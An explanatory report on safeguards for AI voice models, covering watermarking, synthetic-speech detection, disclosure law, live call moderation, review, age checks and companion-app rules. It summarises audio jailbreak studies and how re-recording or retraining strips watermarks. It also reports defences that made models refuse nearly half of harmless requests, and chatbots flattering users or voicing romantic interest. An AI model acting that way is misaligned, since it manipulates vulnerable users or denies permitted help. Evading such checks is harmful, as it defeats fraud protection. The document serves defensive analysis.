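Suppose ε is one-fiftieth of σ, and the call to Ruth's father provides ten seconds of audio at 16,000 samples a second. Then √n is 400, and the watermark is eight standard deviations above zero. If the detector flags recordings above four standard deviations, it will almost never miss the watermark, and it will wrongly flag an unmarked recording about once in 32,000 times. A website that checked a million human recordings a day would still wrongly flag about 32 of them.

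Ordinary handling weakens the mark. The figures below are worked out for this simple watermark and are not measurements of a product.

| What happened to the recording | Strength of the mark, in standard deviations | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | Over 99.9% |
| Compression halved the mark | 4 | 50% |
| An editor kept only two seconds | 3.6 | 34% |

Re-recording a call can also make its watermark harder to detect. If someone plays the call through a loudspeaker and records it on another phone, the new recording begins at a different moment, so the starting point of the watermark pattern is unknown. The detector can test 1,000 possible alignments, but this raises the chance of a false alarm to about 3%. Raising the detection threshold to 5.4 standard deviations brings false alarms back to one in 32,000, but it also reduces the chance of detecting a mark that compression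 has halved from 50% to about 8%. A claim that a watermark is "99% accurate" therefore means little without the length of the recording, how it was altered and the false-alarm rate.

Meta's open-source watermarking tool AudioSeal uses two neural networks instead of a fixed pattern. A generator adds a quiet signal suited to the speech, and a detector estimates at each moment whether the signal is present, so it can pick out one synthetic sentence in an otherwise human recording. The developers trained the two networks together and altered the audio between them so that the watermark would survive common processing. The watermark can also carry a 16-bit message, enough for 65,536 labels. A company could use these to identify versions of its model, but a service with millions of customers would need a longer message to give each customer a separate label.

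A detector for one company's watermark generally can't detect another's, so the police would have to guess which service the man used or try every company's detector. Diritto Bancario's *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025) reproduces a draft European code whose drafters asked for advice on shared verifiers, which would let people check for many companies' watermarks in one place.

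### Detectors and open weights

A synthetic-speech detector looks for traces of synthesis without needing a watermark. Developers train it on human and generated recordings, so it may do badly with a new synthesiser that leaves traces not found in those recordings. Its warnings are also hard to use because fraud is rare. Suppose a bank receives 100,000 calls, of which 100 are synthetic, and its detector catches 90% of the synthetic calls but wrongly flags 1% of the human ones. It would flag 90 synthetic calls and 999 human ones, so about eleven of every twelve warnings would be false.

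Some callers who correctly trigger a synthetic-voice warning would be honest, such as a man who has lost his speech and uses a synthetic voice. A bank should therefore respond to a warning by checking the caller's identity in another way rather than hanging up.

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer ensure that the model's speech is watermarked. If separate software adds the watermark after the model generates speech, anyone running the model themselves can skip that step. A developer can instead train the model to produce watermarked speech, which is harder to undo, but someone with the weights can retrain the model to remove the watermark. William Fry's *AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations* explains that European guidelines encourage makers of general-purpose models to build marking into the model itself, partly to help companies that build on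 it.

ConductAtlas found clauses against removing watermarks or similar marks on 282 platforms, but these offer little help because a fraudster with a private copy of a model will ignore them. Even an intact mark may identify only a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A missing mark does not show whether a voice is human or synthetic, because some models never add one.

### Telling the listener

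An honest company can announce at the start of a call that the voice is synthetic, repeat the notice during the call, or use a continuous audible cue such as the metallic effect that Schneier and Raghavan proposed.

A one-sentence notice at the start is clear and takes about three seconds, but people who join the call late or hear only an excerpt online will miss it. If a 30-minute recording has a notice at the start and another every five minutes, a one-minute excerpt chosen at random has about a 16% chance of including a complete notice. With a notice only at the start, the chance is practically zero, while a continuous cue would be in every excerpt.

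A continuous cue, such as a metallic tone, reduces the value of an expressive voice, and listeners have to learn what it means. Dignited's *EU AI Act Now Requires Visible Labels on Deepfakes and AI-Generated Content* reports that in European tests of visual labels, labels with clear text did better than icons alone. An unexplained tone may have the same weakness as a bare icon, although the tests did not cover sound. Repeated spoken disclosures avoid this problem, but they could be cruel during a call with someone who is crying.

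A short business call probably needs only a plain sentence at the start disclosing that the voice is synthetic. A long or emotional conversation also needs reminders, preferably at natural pauses. The model should always answer truthfully when someone asks whether the voice is synthetic. An audible cue makes the most sense for recordings that people are likely to cut up and share.

People may also not believe a notice that a voice is AI. The woman who asked Emma for 100 A's did so because she wasn't sure it was an AI. Nuance Labs' rule that Emma never claims to be human is also weaker than requiring a voice to say at once that it is AI. The voice company Inworld has the stronger rule, requiring customers to tell users clearly and prominently that they are interacting with AI.

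### The law in December 2026

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act divides its duties between providers, who supply AI systems, and deployers, who use them. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) reports the amended dates for marking, and Ropes & Gray's *You talkin' to me* confirms that the amendment did not change the article's other duties.

| Rule | Who must act | What they must do | In force |
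|---|---|---|---|
| Article 50(1) | Providers of AI that talks directly with people | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Article 50(2) | Providers of AI that generates audio and other content | Add a machine-readable mark | Since 2 August 2026 for systems new to the market from that date, and since 2 December for older ones |
| Article 50(4) | Deployers who publish deepfakes | Disclose that the content is artificial | Since 2 August 2026 |

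Emma appeared in November, so Nuance Labs had to mark its output from the first day it offered the avatar in Europe. GPT-Live came out in July, so OpenAI had until 2 December to start marking its output if it had already placed the system on the European market.

Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* explains that, under the European Commission's guidelines, a voice system should disclose that it is AI at the first interaction, and can do so in a spoken statement. Calling the voice an "assistant" is not enough, nor is a sentence buried in the terms and conditions. There is a narrow exception when it is obvious that the speaker is AI, but a company that has worked hard to make its voice sound human will struggle to rely on it. In Europe, a synthetic salesperson therefore has to disclose that it is AI even if the customer never asks.

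Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* describes deepfakes as including audio that resembles existing people, among other things, and falsely appears authentic, so a convincing clone of a real person's voice would be one. An invented voice reading an advertisement probably isn't a deepfake, though its provider still has to mark it. Mondaq's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* notes that evidently artistic or satirical works need only a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work, so a radio play need not interrupt a scene to disclose a synthetic voice.

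A voluntary code of practice suggests how to comply with Article 50 of the EU AI Act, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). For audio-only content, Dignited reports that the final version calls for a spoken disclaimer at the start and reminders in live or long recordings. An earlier draft set the threshold for long recordings at 30 seconds, according to BCLP's *The AI Office has published its first Code of Practice*. Breaking Article 50 itself can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL's *AI Act update*.

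Other laws deal with consent. Besides the Illinois rules on voiceprints, ConductAtlas lists a California statute that protects people from commercial use of their voices without consent, and the extra protection European data law gives biometric data.

In the United States, the main rule on artificial voices in calls concerns the consent of the person called. The Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that existing limits on "artificial or prerecorded" voices cover AI-generated ones, so a caller generally needs that person's prior consent, with exceptions such as emergencies. Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine* states that the commission made AI voices in robocalls illegal, which is slightly too broad, since a clinic could use an AI voice to ring patients who had agreed to such calls. Ruth's permission would not have made the call to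 her father lawful under this rule, because the consent had to come from him.

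## Live checks, monitoring and correction after release

A live check can sometimes end a harmful call in progress. A watermark might have helped the police trace the call to Ruth's father, but it couldn't have stopped it. Because a live check runs while people are still talking, it often has to assess half a sentence in less than a second.

### A live check during a GPT-Live call

A user might ask GPT-Live to pose as his landlady's bank so that he can record a kind voice asking for her card number.

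1. His speech reaches the model, and OpenAI's servers transcribe it as he talks.
2. Software checks what he has said so far. It may recognise the scam before the model answers.
3. If the model starts to play the bank clerk, the software checks its output too.
4. When a check finds something potentially unsafe, the system can steer the model towards a safer answer, interrupt it, play a spoken safety message or show support resources as text. In higher-risk cases it can end the call.
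5. Afterwards, OpenAI can take action against the account. It uses the same monitoring, review and enforcement for voice as for text.

Some safeguards are specific to a subject. OpenAI has automated monitors that can end a call if it seems to concern biological or chemical weapons, or give the user a worse service after repeated abuse. HotHardware's *OpenAI's GPT-Live Lets ChatGPT Listen And Talk At The Same Time* reports that the company also adapted ChatGPT's existing self-harm support, including the offer of a crisis helpline, for voice conversations.

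OpenAI's system card has no figures for how quickly the checks work, how much misuse they catch or how often they interrupt innocent people, so any calculation has to use assumed numbers.

### How much the user hears

At 150 words a minute, a voice speaks 2.5 words a second, so a check that takes 400 milliseconds lets about one word through unless the system delays playback. A recording that stops after one word, such as "Please", is useless to a scammer posing as a bank clerk.

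But a check usually needs several words before it can recognise a scam. Let w be the seconds of speech it needs, d the time it takes to decide, and b the delay before playback. The user hears about

2.5 × (w + d − b)

words of the harmful passage. If the check needs two seconds of speech and 0.4 seconds to decide, he hears six words. Delaying playback by 0.4 seconds reduces this to five. To hold back all six, the system would have to run 2.4 seconds behind, and the conversation would feel like a walkie-talkie again.

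A cascade can often synthesise speech faster than it plays it, so a check can run ahead of playback without adding delay. A full-duplex model can't work far ahead, because its next words depend on whether the user laughs, objects or cries. When GPT-Live passes a difficult question to another OpenAI model, however, it keeps chatting while that model works. This gives software some time in which it could check the finished answer before GPT-Live says it.

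Interrupting a reply can also be dangerous. "You can take these together only if your doctor agrees" is good advice, but a user who hears only the first five words might poison himself. After a false alarm, the system should tell the user that the answer was incomplete.

### Checking words and checking sound

A transcript filter works for the landlady's case because the request for her card number is spoken in words. It would miss a sob or a child-like voice, and any mistakes the speech recogniser makes end up in the text it checks.

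An audio classifier is software trained on labelled recordings to recognise a property of a sound. It could detect Emma's shrieking without a transcript, and probably faster than a filter that relies on words. OpenAI's voice-match classifier for GPT-4o was an audio classifier.

Sound is also ambiguous. A scream may belong to a radio play or a fake kidnapping, and a classifier that detects only the scream can't distinguish them. A sensible design assesses words and sound together, so that "Mum, they've got me" spoken in terror during a telephone call receives more attention than the same line in a rehearsal, although a user can still lie about rehearsing.

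### How much moderation catches

In *Synthetic Voices, Real Threats*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to make five commercial speech systems read harmful text aloud, then tested possible defences. Moderation by the provider worked best. Many speech models produce text alongside their audio, so the provider can run a filter over that text and withhold the audio if the filter flags it.

The filter caught between 57% and 93% of the harmful attempts, depending on the type. The 93% is a best case, in which the provider could completely undo one kind of disguise. Without that advantage, the filter caught 72% of the same attempts, and its best result for any type was 85%. The researchers tested it on only one of the five systems, GPT-4o-mini-audio.

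In the test, the filter could wait for the full text, but on a full-duplex call it would have to act sooner. The researchers also report no false-alarm rate for this defence, and a filter that catches 85% of harmful speech would be useless if it also blocked half of all speech. Still, providers have little reason not to check text that their models already produce. OpenAI gives transcripts and response text to companies that use GPT-Live-1 through its API, so they can run such a filter themselves.

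Checking audio after someone has posted it online is harder. A leading detector of synthetic speech recognised no more than a quarter of the clips from GPT-4o-mini-audio. Transcribing the clips and filtering the text caught at least 66% of them, but far fewer after researchers altered the recordings to evade detection.

### What the extra protection costs

Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, measured how much two simple defences hinder legitimate users. They tested ten open models with 100 harmful and 100 harmless spoken requests. The defences were VoiceShield, a guard that checks the user's speech before the model answers, and a system prompt that told the model to be careful. The table averages the results over the ten models and, for harmful requests, over six conditions (five types of attack and the same requests spoken plainly).

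| Defence | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 17.1% |
| Input guard | 16.5% | 30.7% |
| Defensive prompt | 6.4% | 46.1% |

The prompt stopped far more of the harmful requests, but models that used it also refused almost half of the harmless ones. The guard's effect varied widely by type of attack. It cut the success rate of one type from 17.6% to 0.4%, but that of the most successful type only from 45.8% to 44.1%.

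Delay was a smaller problem, because the guard took 0.136 seconds, about as long as a voice takes to say a third of a word. Blocking a request could also save time, since the model didn't have to compose a reply.

Refusals of harmless requests matter more on a public service, where these requests greatly outnumber harmful ones. Suppose 1,000 of a million requests are harmful. At the rates in the table, the guard would stop 80 harmful requests that would otherwise succeed, and refuse about 136,000 more harmless ones. The prompt would stop 181 harmful requests and refuse about 290,000 more harmless ones. Real users would probably see fewer refusals, since the harmless requests came from a test set designed for studying attacks, and few people ask about anything so sensitive. Feng and colleagues did not test commercial or full-duplex systems.

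### One correct flag in twelve

Suppose a service hosts a million conversations and 0.1% of them involve misuse. Its live check detects 90% of the misuse and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate conversations.

| | Conversations | Flags |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 1,000 | 900 |
| Legitimate use | 999,000 | 9,990 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flags (8.3%) are correct. Catching the 100 missed cases of misuse would raise this proportion to just 9.1%, while reducing the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 47%.

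A flag is therefore weak evidence, and the response should depend on what happens if it is wrong. Let p be the chance that the flag is right, B the harm that a response prevents when it is right, and C the harm it does when it is wrong. The response is worthwhile if pB is greater than (1 − p)C, or equivalently if

C/B < p/(1 − p)

With 900 correct flags and 9,990 wrong ones, there are about 11 wrong flags for every correct one. Responding to a single flag is therefore justified only if a mistaken response does less than about one-eleventh of the harm that a correct response prevents.

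| Response | What a mistake costs | Reasonable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Steer the reply | A slightly cautious answer | One flag |
| Show support resources as text | A moment's distraction | One flag |
| Play a safety message | An awkward break, and perhaps offence | A second sign of danger |
| Interrupt the reply | A lost or misleadingly incomplete answer | Strong evidence, or a very serious danger |
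| End the call | The user loses the conversation, possibly during a crisis | Strong evidence, after gentler responses fail |
| Close the account | The user loses the service | A person has reviewed the case |

Severe harms justify acting on weaker evidence. If a system seems to be producing sexual speech in a child's voice, it should stop the audio at once and correct any mistake later. Suicide risk is different because ending the call may be harmful even when the check is right. Someone who has just said he wants to die needs the system to keep talking with him while it helps him reach a person.

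### Human review and appeals

A person can judge a flag better than software can, but listening takes time. At five minutes each, the 10,890 flags would take about 908 hours to review. If each of the more than 150 million people who use ChatGPT's voice features in a week had one conversation, and the same rates applied, reviewing the flags would require about 3,400 full-time reviewers. So a large service can't have people review every flag, but it can have them review those that might lead to a serious penalty.

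Reviewers make mistakes too. If they got 5% of the 10,890 cases wrong, they would confirm 855 cases of misuse but also label about 500 legitimate conversations as misuse. More than a third of the resulting account closures would be unjust.

Appeals can correct most wrongful closures. The company should tell the user which conversation and which rule led to the closure, and a second reviewer should review the case without knowing the first reviewer's reasons. Users who have lost access to the voice also need a way to appeal in writing. If everyone appealed and the second reviewer was also wrong 5% of the time, only about 25 legitimate users would remain shut out. About 43 misusers would get back in, which seems an acceptable tradeoff.

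A company can't tell from flagged conversations how much misuse its live check misses. In this example, the check misses 100 cases among more than 989,000 unflagged conversations. Reviewers who listened to 1,000 of these, chosen at random, would have only about a 10% chance of finding any of the missed cases. The company's own testers can measure misses better by making forbidden requests at known times and counting how many the live check catches. This also avoids having strangers listen to 1,000 users' conversations.

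### Patterns across conversations

A nephew who uses a warm voice to turn his aunt against her daughter may never trigger a live check, because each call sounds kind. Help Net Security's *Sycophantic chatbots and the harms that build over many chats* describes this as a general weakness of moderation that examines one output at a time. A company that wants to detect gradual manipulation has to keep some information from one call to the next.

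A provider can keep a record of each user's flags across conversations. Suppose 0.1% of users are misusers, and that misusers trigger a flag in 90% of their conversations while other users trigger one in 1%. A user flagged in both of two conversations then has about an 89% chance of being a misuser. This assumes that false alarms are independent, but an actor who rehearses a kidnapping every evening will be flagged as reliably as a criminal, so a person needs to interpret even a long list of flags. The record should also lead to some action. Jonathan Gavalas's family alleges that Google's systems flagged his account 38 times without restricting it.

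Voice recordings can reveal a person's identity, health and mood, and may include relatives in the next room who never agreed to be recorded. A company can delete most of the audio and still store the date and category of each flag for months, which reveals less. But without the audio, a reviewer can't tell whether a frightening sentence was a threat or a joke. A fair compromise would be to keep short recordings of what was said around serious flags until the time for appeal has passed.

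When a business uses a voice model through an API, the developer's account record describes the business, so if the business calls thousands of pensioners, the developer may see only one busy customer. The developer should check what proportion of the business's calls are flagged and give the people called a way to complain.

### Rate limits and session breaks

A rate limit caps how often someone can do something. If an account may receive only 100 refusals a day, someone who needs 10,000 attempts to find a fault has to wait about 100 days or open more accounts. The company needs to store only a count, so the limit has almost no effect on privacy. Counting refusals is fairer than counting minutes because it doesn't penalize people who simply talk a lot. A vulnerable user who keeps asking for something harmful might still reach the limit, so the message they see should include an offer of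 help.

Session breaks need only a timer, but deciding when to interrupt is hard. tportal's *Bez umjetnih stanki* reports that OpenAI designed the new ChatGPT Voice for longer conversations, and that its product lead has talked to it for 30 to 40 minutes on walks. A reminder after two hours in one session would not interrupt him, but it would also miss someone who talks for 90 minutes four times a day.

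Even a well-timed reminder may not achieve much. Help Net Security reports research finding that a warning doesn't fully protect even a rational user from being drawn into delusions by a chatbot that keeps agreeing. Some people also still perceive a chatbot as human after being told it is a machine. A break is little trouble, though, so it is still worth suggesting, and the model can wait for a natural pause to do so.

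### Finding out who is a child

Age assurance means finding out, with some confidence, whether a user is an adult. The user can state an age, show a document or let software estimate it. A stated age is easy to fake. A document is more reliable, but the company then holds proof of the user's name alongside recordings of their voice.

Estimating age from the voice avoids asking users for a document to prove it, but the method is unreliable, judging by the systems that mistook an older speaker reading childish lines for a child. Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 users are children, and software recognises 90% of the children but mistakes 10% of the adults for children. It will flag 9,000 children and 9,000 adults. The company could give everyone flagged a more cautious version of the voice, and collect documents only from adults who choose to provide them to get the ordinary version.

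Parents can do part of this work. Engadget's *ChatGPT's new voice mode will slow down if you tell it to* reports that they can turn off ChatGPT Voice for their teenagers. If they leave it on, OpenAI may notify them when it detects signs of possible self-harm. A notification could save a child's life, but a false alarm might reveal a private conversation to a parent the child has good reason to fear. When there is time, a person should review each notification before OpenAI sends it.

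### Detecting growing reliance

Detecting emotional reliance takes the most information. A company could look for calls that grow longer each week, more calls at night, distress at saying goodbye, and fewer mentions of friends. It can detect the first two from call times and durations alone, but the others require a person or software to analyse what users say about the most personal parts of their lives.

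None of these signs is conclusive. A nurse on night shifts may call at 3 a.m. because everybody she knows is asleep. A company should therefore start by measuring how long calls last, and ask the user's permission before analysing the content of conversations over several weeks. It could then ask how the user is getting on, and make the voice do less to prolong the call.

Monitoring the voice's own behaviour is also worthwhile and intrudes less on the user. Help Net Security reports an analysis of more than 391,000 messages involving users who had poor outcomes with chatbots. The systems flattered or agreed excessively in over 70% of the messages, and were 7.4 times more likely to express romantic interest after the user had done so. The researchers chose people who had come to harm, so the figures can't be used to estimate how common this behaviour is overall. A developer could count how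 often its voice declares love after a user does, without building a psychological profile of anyone.

Suddenly cutting off a user who is emotionally reliant on the AI could make matters worse. When the companion app Replika changed its policy, users mourned the altered companion as if they had lost a person. HotHardware reports that OpenAI plans to keep monitoring emotional reliance on GPT-Live. OpenAI will have to decide what to do for the users it identifies as reliant.

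### What disappears on a private computer

All of these protections work only when the developer or one of its customers runs the service. When someone downloads a model and runs it on their own computer, the developer can't check the call, count refusals, ask the user's age or suggest a break. The user gets complete privacy from the developer, which benefits someone who wants to talk about an illness but also protects a fraudster.

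A model running on a user's own computer keeps the limits trained into it unless the user trains them away. People who build local apps could add checks and timers. These would help an honest user who wants them, such as a father setting up a voice for his son, but anyone who controls the computer can remove them.

Some developers promise protections that don't make sense for a local model. The card for a downloadable copy of Microsoft's speech model VibeVoice lists three: a spoken AI disclaimer, a hidden watermark and a log of users' requests, kept to detect abuse. Model weights are only numbers, so logging works only if the surrounding software sends the requests somewhere, and a local user can leave that software out.

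### When a safeguard fails

Suppose a voice has begun to cry when several users say goodnight. The developer will hear about this sooner if users can report it during the call, for example by saying "report this", and agree to attach the last minute of audio. Someone who receives a call from the voice may have no account, so the developer also needs a public address for complaints.

The first task is to limit the damage. Retraining may take weeks, but the developer can change a live check the same day, perhaps by playing a short recorded goodbye whenever the voice starts to sob. It could also return to an older model. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT can now listen and talk at the same time*, OpenAI kept its previous voice modes available for the time being when it introduced GPT-Live in July, which would make it easier to switch back.

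Then the developer has to find the cause, correct it and test again. If the voice cried at 2% of goodbyes, about 150 goodbyes without crying would be good evidence that the rate had fallen below 2%. The testers should vary the wording, since the model may have stopped crying only when users say "goodnight". They should also check that the model can still play a sobbing client for a trainee counsellor.

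In a public notice, the developer should state what happened, when, roughly how many people it affected and what has been changed. The developer can leave out any detail that would help someone repeat the fault. It should also contact affected users directly, because people who have been frightened by a voice are unlikely to read the developer's blog.

If the correction fails, the developer may have to withdraw the product or part of it. The developer can often remove one voice, feature or language and leave the rest running. On a hosted service, the removal takes effect everywhere at once.

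### Microsoft's withdrawal of VibeVoice

Withdrawing a published model is much less effective. On 25 August 2025, Microsoft released VibeVoice, a text-to-speech model that could produce up to 90 minutes of expressive conversation between up to four speakers. It could also copy a person's voice from a recording.

Eleven days later, on 5 September, Microsoft removed the code. Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) explains that the company had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". The notice doesn't describe those uses or give their number. Microsoft (2025) had at first presented the step as temporary, disabling the whole repository until it was confident about reopening it.

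Microsoft withdrew only part of what it had published. A copy of its *VibeVoice-1.5B* page from August 2026 still listed that model's weights for download. *VibeVoice*, a page by the outside developer AEmotion Studio, reports that Microsoft took down a larger model on 5 September, but someone had uploaded a copy the day before, and other developers had kept the missing code. AEmotion Studio collected the models and code in one place. Microsoft had released them under the MIT licence, which allows this.

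The withdrawal probably had some effect. It closed Microsoft's own demonstration of the model, made the code a little harder to find and showed that the company disapproved, which may have discouraged casual misuse. It can't have stopped anyone willing to search for a few minutes, and nobody has published figures on whether misuse declined.

Microsoft was more careful with its next speech model, a smaller version of VibeVoice for real-time use, published in December 2025. It came with ready-made voices in a format intended to reduce the risk of deepfakes, and people who wanted a different voice had to contact the company. According to AEmotion Studio, Microsoft left out the component users would need to create their own voices. A determined expert might build a replacement, but that takes more skill than downloading a copy. Leaving out a dangerous component before release seems to have protected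 people better than removing it eleven days later.

### Companion services in California and China

California and China both regulate services that people use for companionship. California's SB 243 became law in October 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Five Chinese government bodies published rules on human-like interaction on 10 April 2026, according to Latham & Watkins. Those rules took effect on 15 July. The table compares China's rules, mostly as Just Security describes them, with SB 243 as enacted.

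| Duty | California | China |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing that the voice is AI | When a reasonable person might think it human, and always to known minors | To every user |
| Reminders to take a break | At least every three hours, for known minors | After two hours of continuous use, for everyone |
| Emotional dependence | No general duty | Providers may not induce it, and must warn about overdependence |
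| Self-harm | A published protocol that includes referral to crisis services | Mental health protection |
| Minors | Measures against sexually explicit images and against telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct | No virtual partners or relatives, plus a minor mode with time limits and alerts to guardians |
| Parental consent | Not required | Required for users under 14 |

Several of California's duties apply only when the company knows that a user is a minor, which gives the company a reason not to find out. China avoids this problem by requiring providers to take measures to verify age, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*. Digital Policy Alert also reports that the rules have providers collect users' ages and details of their guardians, so Chinese teenagers give up more privacy in exchange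 for more protection.

China's rules address the dangers of an expressive voice more directly. They forbid "excessively catering to users" in ways that create dependence or damage real relationships, as well as emotional manipulation that leads users to act against their own interests. They also require a convenient way to leave, so a voice that pleads with users to stay could break more than one rule. California's limits on sexual content for minors cover images and certain statements, but do not clearly cover a sexual tone of voice.

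The Chinese standard is harder to apply because "excessively" is a matter of opinion, whereas a regulator can time a call. A cautious company might respond by making its voice cold to everyone. California gives injured people a clearer remedy by letting them sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

It isn't always obvious which services these laws cover. According to tportal, OpenAI says it isn't trying to build a companion, but California's definition depends on whether a system can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. A voice assistant that sounds warm and remembers past conversations might qualify. The law exempts some customer service bots and simple voice-controlled speakers.

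Google says that Gemini referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline many times. If California's law had applied to him, those referrals might have met its duty to refer users to crisis services, but they did not prevent his death. China's rules would also have required checking whether the voice made him dependent on it. Because he was 36, California's law would not have entitled him to reminders to take a break.
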